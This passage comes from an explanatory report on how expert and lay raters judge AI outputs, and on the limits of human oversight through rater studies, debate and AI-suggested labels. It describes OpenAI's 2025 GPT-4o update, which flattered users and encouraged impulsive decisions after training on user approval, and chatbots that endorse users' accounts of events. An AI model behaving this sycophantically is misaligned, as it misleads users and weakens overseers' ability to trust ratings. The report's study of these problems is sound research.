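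A and C disagreed most clearly about boundaries, and their scores differed because of their standards rather than noise. C gave a high score only if the chatbot explicitly reminded users that it was an AI and not a professional. A was satisfied if the answer didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. As a result, C gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2, while A gave scores of 3, 4 and 5.

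Other parts of the explanation are less well supported. Jafari and colleagues describe C as seeing more potential for harm than the others, because C gave the highest scores on the two harm factors, 4.73 and 4.78. But they write in their methods that 5 is the best score on every factor. If so, C thought the answers were nearly harmless, and was stricter about disclaimers but not more worried overall.

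The psychiatrists may not have kept the eight factors separate either. Across all three, scores for severity and likelihood of harm correlated at 0.91. B's scores for empathy and boundaries correlated at 0.90, which suggests a halo effect. The eight scores may therefore contain much less information than they appear to.

Averaging the scores hides such differences. In this invented example, three raters score two answers on boundaries:

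| Answer | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggests a therapist, never mentions being an AI | 5 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Suggests a therapist, vaguely mentions being an AI | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Nobody thought the first answer deserved a 3. One rater considered it excellent and two considered it poor, but a model trained on the averages would treat it the same as an answer that everyone found mediocre. Something similar would happen with the real data, where A's average for boundaries was 3.8 and C's was 2.1. The midpoint is about 3, a score that C hardly ever gave.

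A middle score could still be a reasonable compromise if a developer chose it deliberately. Jafari and colleagues object that averaging produces this compromise without anyone noticing. They recommend asking experts to state their outlook before rating, keeping ratings from different outlooks separate, and sending the most disputed answers for closer human review.

Three people can't show how common each outlook is among psychiatrists. The researchers picked them partly for their different specialities and approaches, which probably increased disagreement, and all three had trained in the United States. With only one person per outlook, we can't tell whether a difference in ratings reflects a school of thought or a personal habit. No one rated the same answer twice, so some of the apparent disagreement may come from raters being inconsistent. Jafari and colleagues present the result as proof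 that such disagreement can happen, and call for studies with other panels.

### Clinicians who mostly agreed

Clinicians can agree on questions about suicide. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) tested an evaluation called VERA-MH on 90 simulated conversations between chatbots and AI-played users, whose suicide risk ranged from none to immediate. Three clinicians from a team of six rated each conversation on five aspects of safety, such as whether the chatbot asked about suicidal thoughts and guided the user to human care.

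Their Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, was 0.77. The three psychiatrists in the study by Jafari and colleagues had an overall alpha of 0.15.

*What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) also found better agreement, at least on some questions. Two raters with clinical training independently coded 60 answers that GPT-5.6 had written to Reddit users who were venting or asking for advice. They looked for soothing (comforting the user), reframing (offering another way of seeing the situation) and endorsing (agreeing with the user's account of what happened or who was to blame).

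| Study | Raters | Task | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jafari and colleagues | Three psychiatrists | Score eight factors from 1 to 5 | Alpha 0.15 |
| Bentley and colleagues | Six clinicians, three per conversation | Complete a 30-item form on defined behaviours | Alpha 0.77 |
| Chi and colleagues | Two raters with clinical training | Mark nine behaviours as present or absent, then rate their severity | Kappa 0.80 (soothing), 0.69 (reframing), 0.40 (endorsing) |

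The tasks probably explain much of the difference. It is easier to judge whether a chatbot asked a direct question about suicidal thoughts than whether its empathy deserves a 3 or a 4. Under the VERA-MH rubric, a chatbot is also suboptimal if it doesn't explicitly tell the user that it is an AI, which is the issue that divided A and C. Clinicians who follow the rubric will agree on this whatever they think about disclaimers. That makes the ratings more consistent, but the people who wrote the rubric could have decided the issue wrongly.

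Agreement also depends on how varied the rated material is. Bentley and colleagues included users at every level of risk, and their clinicians' ratings ranged widely, from best practice to high potential for harm. Chi and colleagues chose answers with both low and high endorsement. Variety gives raters clear differences to agree on, which raises chance-corrected agreement for the same reason that similar answers lower the ICC.

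The effect of training on agreement is harder to assess. Bentley's clinicians practised with the rubric beforehand and received feedback after every 30 conversations. Their agreement (alpha) was 0.81 on the first 30 and 0.77 over all 90, so the feedback didn't visibly improve agreement, though it may have kept it from falling. All six clinicians worked for Spring Health, the company that ran the study, and the researchers note that a shared workplace culture may have inflated agreement.

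Even with these advantages, the three clinicians were unanimous on only 75 per cent of ratings. When two clinicians disagreed, they most often chose "best practice" and "high potential for harm", which are at opposite ends of the scale. The rubric makes such large disagreements more likely because the worst behaviour on the form determines the rating. A clinician who thinks the chatbot should have given a crisis number has to rate the answer as potentially harmful, while a colleague who thinks the number wasn't needed may find nothing wrong.

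Some other studies report agreement as a raw percentage, which can make it look higher. In *Training Therapeutic Judges and Multi-Agent Systems for Human-Aligned Mental Health Support*, Rahman, Badawi and colleagues (2026) had three licensed clinicians rate 267 AI answers on a five-point scale. They report 96 per cent agreement after reducing the scores to adequate or inadequate, so that a 4 and a 5 count as the same verdict. If nine in ten answers were rated adequate, two clinicians assigning verdicts at random in that proportion would agree 82 per cent of the time, and 96 per cent agreement would correspond to an unweighted kappa of 0.78.

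Correcting for chance matters more when the percentage agreement is lower. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), psychiatrists and psychologists agreed 71 to 77 per cent of the time on whether an answer was desirable. That would be a kappa of 0.42 to 0.54 if half the answers were desirable, but only 0.09 to 0.28 if four-fifths were, which is no better than the agreement among Jafari's psychiatrists.

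### Friendly answers that take the user's side

Chi and colleagues also gave lay raters the same kind of task, so their study is the most direct comparison of clinical and lay raters on AI support. They recruited 94 American adults through Prolific, and about three of them rated each answer.

The lay raters' ICC was 0.29 for soothing, 0.27 for reframing and 0.08 for endorsing. They agreed much less than the clinically trained raters did, and about as much as Jafari's psychiatrists, who had different material and a vaguer task. A clinical qualification evidently doesn't guarantee better agreement than lay raters reach in another study.

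The researchers then checked the lay raters' majority verdicts against cases on which both trained raters agreed.

| Behaviour | Found by lay majority when present | Correctly marked absent by lay majority |
|---|---|---|
| Soothing | 86% | 59% |
| Reframing | 67% | 80% |
| Endorsing | 60% | 86% |

Lay raters marked comfort as present in 41 per cent of the cases where both trained raters had found none, and they missed 12 of the 30 endorsements. These errors don't cancel out, because both favour the chatbot by giving it credit for warmth and overlooking something it may be doing wrong.

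Suppose a user writes that a friend hasn't replied because she no longer cares. An answer can acknowledge that this hurts without agreeing that the friend has stopped caring. If the friend was only busy, agreeing may deepen a quarrel. Endorsing the user's view isn't always a fault, because some users have been treated badly. Chi and colleagues didn't measure whether endorsement harmed anyone.

When the researchers told GPT-5.6 to answer as a close friend, the share of its answers that agreed with users' interpretations of events was 13 percentage points higher than when they told it to answer as a therapist. Two AI judges measured this, and their scores matched those of the trained raters reasonably well. Yet lay raters found the two versions about equally helpful, giving the friend 2.87 and the therapist 2.78 on a scale from 0 to 4. A developer who relied on such ratings would have no reason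 to prefer the version that agreed with users less often.

The trained raters only coded behaviours, so the study doesn't show whether they would have rated the therapist version as more helpful. They also found endorsement hard to code, with a kappa of just 0.40, and the detection test left out the cases on which they disagreed. When Chi and colleagues averaged the scores within each group, the lay and trained averages for endorsement had a kappa of 0.41. Lay raters could therefore detect endorsement to some extent, but their individual judgments were very noisy, and averaging recovered part of what they had noticed.

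### Therapists who preferred the AI's answers

Clinicians and lay people can also reach the same overall verdict. In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?*, Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2025) took 90 questions from a public counselling forum and paired a licensed therapist's answer to each with one from ChatGPT, Gemini or Llama. The raters were 150 members of the public and 23 licensed therapists, and the instructions didn't mention AI.

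Both groups rated the AI answers higher for clarity, support, respect and overall appeal. The therapists also found them more professionally acceptable. The trained writers who judged fiction may have been loyal to their profession's way of writing. If the therapists had been too, they should have preferred the human answers.

The public's preference was statistically much more certain than the therapists'. All 15 comparisons for the public easily passed the researchers' strict threshold for multiple testing, but only three of the therapists' 18 did. The therapists' preference may have been just as strong, because a group of 23 produces less certain results than a group of 150 even when their preferences are equally strong.

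The AI answers were longer and more positive in tone, so both groups may have responded to style. The therapists' answers came from a public message board and may not have been their best work. High ratings for an answer also don't show that it would help a patient.

A newer study, *Mind Companion* (2026), had a similar result. Eleven mental health professionals compared replies from GPT-5.2 with a human therapist's original replies, without knowing which was which, and rated GPT-5.2 higher on every dimension. They judged its replies to be in line with acceptance and commitment therapy, a school of psychotherapy, 90 per cent of the time, compared with 38 per cent for the therapist. But seven of the eleven had no more than basic knowledge of that school. The study also had no lay group, so it can't show whether professional training affected the preference.

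Despite their ratings, 70 per cent of the therapists surveyed by Wang and colleagues said they were extremely unlikely to recommend a chatbot for the sort of advice given in therapy. Many worried about incorrect or harmful advice. The survey couldn't test whether therapists would spot harmful advice more often than the public would, because the researchers had checked beforehand that no answer contained any.

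## People checking AI answers they cannot fully verify

Most raters in the studies so far could judge an output for themselves by reading it carefully. Careful reading is not enough when a model's answers draw on more knowledge of the subject than the person checking them has.

Researchers can study the problem by choosing questions to which they know the answers and the participants don't. A participant sees the model's answer, sometimes gets help in checking it, and then accepts or rejects it. Suppose each question has two possible answers, so rejecting one means choosing the other. If the model is right on a share $a$ of the questions, and the participant accepts a share $q$ of its right answers and rejects a share $d$ of its wrong ones, the participant's accuracy is

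$$aq + (1-a)d$$

Somebody who accepted everything would score $a$. Checking improves on that only if

$$(1-a)d > a(1-q)$$

Participants have to reject more wrong answers than right ones. A model that is right 75 per cent of the time gives three right answers for every wrong one, so participants must be more than three times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one. If the model is right 96 per cent of the time, they must be more than 24 times as likely.

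### When specialists knew more than the models

GPQA, a 2023 set of very hard science questions, gives an idea of how far specialists can outperform other capable people. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, reports that experts with PhDs answered 65 per cent correctly and skilled non-experts 34 per cent, even though the non-experts could search the web. The questions have four options, so guessing would give 25 per cent.

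Models have since overtaken both groups. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a model released in September 2026, lists scores of 96.0 per cent for that model, 95.3 for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 93.7 for Claude Fable 5.1. Vals AI, another testing company, says on its results page, *GPQA Diamond*, that it no longer runs the test on new models because scores have saturated. The comparison with people is rough because the models' scores are for the hardest 198 questions, whereas the human figures appear to describe the full set.

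A specialist's disagreement with a model is weaker evidence of a model error when the model is more accurate. Suppose an expert is right 65 per cent of the time and a model 40 per cent, and their mistakes are independent. When exactly one of them is right, it is the expert 74 per cent of the time. If the model is instead right 96 per cent of the time, that figure falls to 7 per cent. An expert who overruled the more accurate model at every disagreement would make the final answers much less accurate.

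### Questioning a model that is right three times out of four

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested whether ordinary people could do better than accepting every AI answer. They recruited 192 people through Prolific and gave each person four questions, each with two possible answers. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Participants first estimated the probability of each answer on their own. They then questioned GPT-3.5, an old OpenAI model, for as long as they liked and revised their estimates. Participants knew the model was right most of the time but not always. In the researchers' earlier test, it had answered exactly three of each participant's four questions correctly.

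Participants were right 55 per cent of the time on their own and 71 per cent after talking to the model. The model alone was right 75 per cent of the time, and the difference between 71 and 75 per cent was statistically significant.

This happened because participants did not meet the condition above. Their final answers were right on 72 of the 192 questions the model got wrong (37.5 per cent). Their overall accuracy was 71 per cent, so they must have rejected about 18 per cent of the model's right answers. They were therefore about twice as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one, but they needed to be three times as likely.

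Also, 20 of the 72 successes involved no detection, because GPT-3.5 gave the right answer during the chat after giving the wrong one in the earlier test. In 40 others, participants got it to contradict itself, pieced together the right answer from what it told them, or did both. Looking for contradictions is a sensible way to question a model that makes things up as it goes along, but it would not work if the model's wrong answers were consistent.

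Half the participants also read two arguments by the model, one for each answer. Their final accuracy was 73 per cent, compared with 69 per cent for the others, but the researchers found no significant overall benefit. The arguments seemed to help when the model was wrong, though the researchers had not planned that analysis. Telling people about a possible £6 bonus made no detectable difference.

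### Twenty minutes of research per question

The participants in that experiment spent about seven minutes on each question and couldn't look anything up. For a second experiment, Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers in Britain and paid most of them at least $840 to work through 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, a participant made a first estimate, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, made a second estimate, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes without using AI. GPT-4's answers were again right 75 per cent of the time.

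In one question, participants had to choose the better of two Lojban translations of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry". GPT-4 argued that one translation used a verb for crying and the other a verb for screaming. A participant who knew no Lojban could still look up both verbs.

Half the participants also received a list of points to research, written by GPT-4. They were right 73 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent for those without the list. The lists may have been poor, since subject experts thought only about 40 per cent of the suggestions would be useful to a non-expert. But neither group did better than someone who accepted every answer without doing any research, although participants spent about 16 hours each on it.

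Participants' research also made them more confident in GPT-4's answers on average, even when the answers were wrong. This happened even in a later wave of the experiment that paid participants $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute it to confirmation bias, people's tendency to look for and favour information that fits what they already believe. They suggest that people grew more confident whenever they found support for any claim in the answer. Suppose a chatbot correctly says that methotrexate treats rheumatoid arthritis and that patients need regular blood tests, but wrongly says to take it daily. A rater who confirms the first two claims may become more confident in the third.

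Another possible explanation is that web sources mislead everybody on the questions GPT-4 got wrong, and that these sources, not the AI, misled the participants. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need to see how people who never saw GPT-4's answers did on those questions.

The ten people who worked without AI averaged 73 per cent, about the same as the others, but their scores varied much more. Two scored 89.6 and 87.5 per cent, higher than all 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, while two others scored 50 and 58.3 per cent. Seeing the AI's answer may have pulled both strong and weak participants towards GPT-4's own score of 75 per cent. If so, a developer who shows an AI's answer to a first-rate expert could lose much of the expertise it is paying for. Ten people are too few to establish this, and the researchers didn't assign them at random.

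A developer can also compare the result of a person's unassisted research with the AI's answer. If the person is right 73 per cent of the time, the AI is right 75 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent, they will agree on 61.5 per cent of two-option questions and be right on 89 per cent of those. The developer could accept these answers and send the rest to somebody else. People and AI systems probably share some mistakes, so the true figure would be lower than 89 per cent.

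Recchia and colleagues also found no significant difference between participants with and without professional experience in medicine or law. This is weak evidence against expertise, because only 16 people reported medical experience and 10 reported legal experience. Those counts include students and people in the group without AI. The analysis also compared performance across all the questions, most of which had nothing to do with medicine. A surgeon who did very well on surgery questions could therefore still have had an average overall score because of questions on other topics, such as contract law and Lojban.

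### Why better models leave experts less to add

In an earlier, more encouraging study from 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues found that people who consulted a language model did better than either the model or people alone. They suggested that participants' questioning strategies had helped.

Recchia and colleagues looked again at the conversations from that study. On general-knowledge questions, participants who ended up with the right answer had sent the model an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who ended up wrong. In a replication, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. If cross-examination were exposing the model's mistakes, one would expect longer conversations to help. The researchers suggest that participants often answered the question themselves if they knew the answer and otherwise trusted the model.

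The evidence for this is indirect, because hard questions lead to both long conversations and wrong answers. The pattern also didn't appear in a reading-comprehension task where people with a model again beat the model alone. *Confirmation Bias* (2026), the published version of the paper, says only that the strategy "likely contributed" to the earlier success.

Still, it is worth working out what the strategy implies for experts. Suppose a person knows a share $k$ of the answers for certain and trusts the model on the rest. If the model is equally accurate on the questions that the person knows and on those that they don't, their combined accuracy is

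$$k + (1-k)a$$

This exceeds the model's accuracy by $k(1-a)$, the share of questions that the person knows the answer to and the model gets wrong. The table compares two hypothetical raters, a lay person who knows 10 per cent of the answers and an expert who knows 60 per cent.

| Accuracy of the model alone | With the lay rater | With the expert | Expert's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 64% | 84% | 20 points |
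| 75% | 77.5% | 90% | 12.5 points |
| 96% | 96.4% | 98.4% | 2 points |

The expert knows the same amount in the first and last rows, but the model makes fewer mistakes in the last row for the expert to correct.

A two-point improvement may still be worthwhile. In every row the expert corrects 60 per cent of the model's mistakes, and a hospital would want them corrected if each one could kill a patient. However, the calculation assumes that the model is as likely to make mistakes on questions experts can answer as on questions they can't. As developers train models on more of what experts have written, the remaining mistakes will probably be concentrated on questions that experts can't answer either, so the expert will correct a smaller share of them.

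Recchia and colleagues cite a review by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues that is consistent with this. It covers 106 experiments in which people worked with AI. The combination usually did better than either alone when people were better than the AI at the task, but usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

This does not prove that oversight by less informed people must fail. The 2026 version of *Confirmation Bias* stresses that the two experiments tested only simple methods and provide little evidence about scalable oversight in general.

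### Debates for judges who already have an opinion

In debate, a more ambitious method, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides which is right. Its supporters hope that false claims are harder to defend than true ones when an opponent can attack them.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 judges, half of whom held mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and half of whom were sceptical. The judges assessed factual claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against scientific articles. In some sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued for and against a claim over three rounds, citing sources, and the judge could question them. In others, the judge heard from a single GPT-4o adviser, which the researchers told to defend the right answer about half the time and the wrong one otherwise.

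| Judges | Correct before and after a debate | Correct before and after a single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream beliefs | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical beliefs | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

The two groups started out almost equally accurate, so holding the mainstream view of the pandemic did not help people much in judging specific claims. For example, someone who rightly believes that masks work might still reject the true claim that homemade cloth masks block fewer viral aerosols than surgical ones.

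The mainstream judges were also easier to mislead. When they started with the right answer and the adviser argued for the wrong one, only 39.5 per cent still had the right answer at the end, compared with 60.9 per cent of the sceptics. Perhaps people who trust published research are more easily persuaded by an adviser that cites it. Doctors and scientists presumably trust it too, so this would be worth testing on them.

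Debate looks good here partly because the researchers compared it with an adviser that is wrong half the time. Such an adviser is much worse than a real system that recommends whichever answer it rates as more likely. Recchia and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they knew of no published test in which an oversight method had beaten that more realistic adviser with human judges and a modern model. If the judges had accepted GPT-4o's preferred answer every time, they might have scored above or below 70.1 per cent.

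Experts often come to a question with a firm opinion, and debate corrected firm wrong opinions less often than tentative ones. Judges who began with a wrong answer and a confidence of at least 70 out of 100 switched to the right answer in a third of debates, compared with 61.5 per cent for those whose confidence was below 40. Rahman and colleagues didn't select either group for expertise, so it is unclear whether confidently mistaken professionals are as hard to correct.

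*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) studied 369 debate judges and found that self-reported expertise gave them no protection against persuasive presentation.

### Labels that the AI suggested first

People who check AI work often begin with the AI's version and correct it. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured how much this changes the result. They hired 410 crowd raters to label quotes from community discussions, mostly in New York, about topics such as vaccination. The New York quotes had 20 possible labels, including mistrust of vaccines and the influence of family and friends. Five people labelled each quote, and a label counted if at least three chose it.

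The raters' labels overlapped with GPT-4's by 40 per cent when they worked without suggestions, and by 81 to 87 per cent when they saw GPT-4's labels first, depending on how the screen presented them. The suggestions didn't save time, but raters who saw them felt more confident.

Showing raters an AI's suggestions can badly distort a test of that AI. Schroeder and colleagues scored GPT-4's labels against raters' labels using F1, where 1 is a perfect match. The same GPT-4 labels averaged 0.47 against those of people who had worked alone and 0.79 against those of people who had seen GPT-4's suggestions.

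GPT-4's suggestions also changed what a reader would conclude about New Yorkers. Without them, the raters found only four quotes in which someone based a decision about vaccination on data, compared with 19 when they had one form of the suggestions.

Some of the extra labels may have been right, because a person keeping track of 20 categories can easily forget one that fits. Many of the labels are matters of interpretation, so there is no answer key to check them against. Agreement among the raters doesn't show that the labels were right either, because the raters all saw the same suggestions.

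Schroeder and colleagues note that crowd raters may be unusually easy to influence, and leave open whether experts would be anchored less. Very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions better than junior ones, but radiologists can check a suggestion against the scan. A public health expert has a less obvious way to check an AI's suggestion that a remark expresses mistrust rather than fear.

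### Knowing the field and knowing the question

Someone with the right degree may still know little about the specific question they are judging. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) compared expertise in the general field with expertise in the specific question, using reports that AI systems had written to answer research questions, mostly in computer science. An AI judge had already scored the reports on criteria such as relevance and citation quality.

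In one part of the study, four computer scientists rated reports on existing questions in or near their own areas. Hwang and colleagues call them near-experts. In another part, the same four and a mathematician served as deep experts. Each wrote five questions on topics they knew intimately, often from their own research, and rated the reports that answered them.

| Agreement with the AI judge on | Near-experts | Deep experts |
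|---|---|---|
| Which report was better overall | 65.0% | 57.3% |
| Relevance | 43.3% | 54.7% |
| Coverage of the question | 58.3% | 60.0% |
| Whether citations supported the claims | 63.3% | 53.3% |

Hwang and colleagues conclude that the AI judge resembles a near-expert more than a deep expert, but the evidence is thin. The difference in overall preference is 7.7 percentage points, and with 60 comparisons in one part and 75 in the other, chance alone would often produce a gap that large. On relevance, the deep experts agreed with the AI more than the near-experts did.

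In a follow-up, the researchers showed raters the AI judge's reasoning in cases where the raters had disagreed with it about relevance. Near-experts and deep experts both kept their own view only about one time in six. But near-experts were more likely to switch to the AI's answer, while deep experts more often called the disagreement a matter of opinion.

This fits the idea that people are less easily swayed on topics they know intimately. But the deep experts had also written the questions, so besides knowing the subject, they knew exactly what they wanted from an answer. There was also no independent standard of correctness, so the near-experts may have been right to switch.

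The study had only five raters, but it points to a practical problem with hiring experts. If a developer recruits people with computer science PhDs to rate answers across the whole field, near-experts will rate most of the answers. The developer would make better use of the same people by sending each question to the person who knows its topic best.

### Expert doubts and happy users at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company had to choose between expert opinion and user ratings in April 2025, when it had prepared an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time.

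Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI also had staff talk to the model. These testers had long experience designing model behaviour and knew the company's written guidelines on it well. Some reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off.

OpenAI launched the update anyway because users had responded well to it, and finished rolling it out on 25 April. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw it on 28 April. The company called the launch "the wrong call" and promised to block future launches over such concerns even when user data is favourable.

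OpenAI thinks user ratings also helped cause the problem. It had added a training reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. If so, users' approval before the launch was not an independent check, because the model had been trained partly to get that kind of approval.

The incident shows that users can approve of a model that its developer soon judges unfit for use, and that expert unease can be worth investigating. It doesn't show that the experts had identified the problem. None of them explicitly reported sycophancy in these tests, and some were more worried about the model's tone and style. The experts were also checking the model against OpenAI's guidelines, which discourage sycophancy, while users were saying what they liked. The two groups may therefore have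 disagreed as much because of their different standards as because of the experts' greater skill.

One failed launch also can't show how often such doubts are justified. If testers feel something is slightly off before most launches, their unease before this one meant very little, and it is easy to give it too much weight once the outcome is known. OpenAI's testers also get lopsided feedback, since nobody finds out whether a model the company held back would have been fine. To learn how far to trust them, OpenAI could have testers record their doubts before every launch, without seeing the user data, and later count how many proved right.

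## Choosing between a few experts and many lay raters

A developer can often buy twenty or more ratings from lay people for roughly the price of one doctor's rating. Averaging that many ratings removes most of the lay raters' noise but none of their shared error. The better choice depends on the amount of noise and shared error in each group, the cost of a rating and the budget for each output.

### The error in a panel's average

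Suppose rater $i$ gives output $j$ the score

$$x_{ij} = q_j + g + s_j + e_{ij}$$

Here $q_j$ is the output's true quality, and $g$ is the group's general generosity, which is the same for every output. $s_j$ is the further error that the whole group makes on this output, and $e_{ij}$ is the rater's own error. When a developer compares outputs, $g$ cancels, so the only errors left are $s_j$ and $e_{ij}$.

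Call the variance of the shared error $T$ and the variance of the individual noise $V$. Averaging $n$ raters leaves the shared error as it was and divides the variance of the noise by $n$, provided the raters' own errors are independent. The expected squared error of the panel's average is then

$$T + \frac{V}{n}$$

If a group's shared errors on two outputs are unrelated, the difference between the outputs' average ratings has twice this error. The doubling applies to both experts and lay raters, so it doesn't affect the choice between them.

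Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, uses a similar formula to work out how many independent judges a panel is worth. If the errors of any two judges have a correlation of $\rho$, then $n$ judges are worth

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

If twelve judges' biases correlate at 0.9, perhaps because they trained together, averaging their ratings reduces bias only as much as averaging 1.1 independent judges would. The noise in the average still falls to 29 per cent of one judge's, so the average looks precise although it is nearly as biased as one person's opinion.

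Much weaker correlations between judges' errors also reduce the value of a panel, as studies of AI judges show. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), the errors of ten AI judges had an average correlation of only 0.21, yet the panel was worth just 3.5 independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that nine AI judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent.

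### The break-even budget

If a rating costs $c$ and the developer spends $B$ on each output, the panel has $n = B/c$ raters and its error is $T + Vc/B$. With the subscripts $E$ for experts and $L$ for lay raters, experts have the smaller error when

$$T_E + \frac{V_E c_E}{B} < T_L + \frac{V_L c_L}{B}$$

If lay raters have the larger shared error, this rearranges to

$$B > \frac{V_E c_E - V_L c_L}{T_L - T_E}$$

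The following figures are invented.

| | Shared error, T | Individual noise, V | Cost of one rating (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.05 | 0.5 | 50 |
| Lay raters | 0.30 | 1.0 | 2 |

The break-even budget is (25 − 2) / 0.25, or $92 per output. The developer should hire lay raters if the budget is below that and experts if it is above.

| Budget per output (dollars) | Experts hired | Error of their average | Lay raters hired | Error of their average |
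|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 0.55 | 25 | 0.34 |
| 100 | 2 | 0.30 | 50 | 0.32 |
| 150 | 3 | 0.22 | 75 | 0.31 |

The number of experts must be whole, so 1.84 rounds up to two, and a developer who wants the same number of experts on every output should switch from lay raters to experts at $100. Tripling the lay panel's budget from $50 to $150 lowers its error by only 0.03, because nearly all of the remaining error is shared among the raters.

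There is no break-even budget if experts share as much error as lay raters do, and the studies of traders and intelligence agents suggest that this can happen. The break-even budget also rises when experts are noisier, like the psychiatrists who disagreed about what a good chatbot answer should contain.

The budget is per output, so the total cost depends on how many outputs are judged. At $92 each, judging 200 test outputs costs $18,400, which many developers could afford, while judging 100,000 training examples costs $9.2 million.

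### What experts and lay raters cost

Recruiters advertise up to $400 an hour for civil rights lawyers to help train AI models, $170 for condensed-matter physicists and up to $120 for software engineers, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. *Metric Match* (2026) reports up to $500 an hour for oncologists.

Typical rates are lower. *The AI Training Rate Card*, from the job board AITraining.jobs, lists the median advertised rate on each recruiting platform in early December 2026. These medians ranged from $37 to $180 an hour for medicine and nursing, and from $20 to $141 for law. Some of that spread is probably because platforms recruit in different countries.

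Expert pay is also hard to separate from crowd pay. Mercor, one of the largest recruiters, offers $50 to $60 an hour in its advertisement *Generalist (Must own MacBook)* to people with a few years' experience in almost any field. PYMNTS reports that experts now make up 30 per cent of participants on Prolific, so researchers who recruit a "crowd" there may get some professionals.

Crowd ratings can be cheap. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) reports a cost of about £0.41 per example for three crowd ratings, including fees. The raters did short labelling tasks, and having them read a long chatbot answer would cost more.

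The formula uses the cost per rating, which depends on time as much as on hourly pay. In the example, a doctor who earns $150 an hour and spends 20 minutes on an output costs $50 per rating. The physicians in the *ProMedical* project needed half an hour per comparison. At $180 an hour, each comparison would cost $90, which would raise the break-even budget to $172. At the same pay, a six-minute rating would cost $18 and the break-even budget would fall to $28, as long as the faster ratings were equally good.

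### Majority votes

When raters pick the better of two answers, developers often take a majority vote instead of an average. If $n$ is odd, each rater is right with probability $p$ and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right with probability

$$\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

The majority vote of 25 raters is right about 85 per cent of the time if each rater is right 60 per cent of the time, but only about 31 per cent of the time if each is right 45 per cent of the time. The Marquis de Condorcet described this pattern in 1785, in which adding voters makes the majority more accurate when each voter is more likely right than wrong, and less accurate when each is more likely wrong.

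An average accuracy of 60 per cent can hide both situations. Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard, and lay raters are right 75 per cent of the time on the easy ones and 45 per cent on the hard ones. A panel of 25 gets nearly all the easy questions right but only 31 per cent of the hard ones, or 65 per cent overall. A panel of nine does slightly better, at 66 per cent. The figure falls towards 50 per cent with very large panels, because the majority gets every hard question wrong.

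For the same $50, the developer in the earlier example could hire one expert instead of 25 lay raters. Suppose the expert is right 80 per cent of the time. Together, the lay raters are right 85 per cent of the time if all questions are equally difficult for them, but only 65 per cent of the time if half the questions are hard. A developer who knows only the lay raters' average accuracy can't tell which case applies.

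In *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016) argue that assuming voters are independent is in fundamental tension with assuming they are competent. In the example, the raters' mistakes on any one hard question are independent, but each rater is more likely wrong than right. Across all the questions, each rater is usually right, but their mistakes cluster on the same questions. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) proved that large crowds are fallible but better than small groups, under premises they consider defensible. Those premises must exclude mixtures like this one, where 25 raters do worse than nine.

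### Training on many outputs

A reward model learns from ratings of thousands of outputs, so much of the noise can average out even if each output gets only one rating. But the model also learns errors that recur from output to output, such as an extra point for a confident tone.

Shared error doesn't always follow a pattern like this. Lay raters might all overrate an answer about one drug and all underrate an answer about another, for unrelated reasons. Let $R$ be the part of $T$ that follows the pattern in question, such as confident tone. If $m$ outputs each get $n$ ratings from different people, the error in what the model learns about that pattern is roughly

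$$R + \frac{T-R}{m} + \frac{V}{nm}$$

With the same invented figures, a total budget of $10,000 and one rating per output, the developer can buy 5,000 lay ratings or 200 expert ones. Error other than the recurring error is at most 0.0003 for the lay raters and 0.0028 for the experts. If neither group had any recurring error, the lay ratings would have about a tenth of the error of the expert ratings. But if lay raters' recurring error were just 0.01 larger than experts', the expert ratings would be better.

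Lay raters can also label more examples. A reward model needs varied examples, and 200 may be too few to teach it much about medicine, however good the labels are.

### More outputs or more raters

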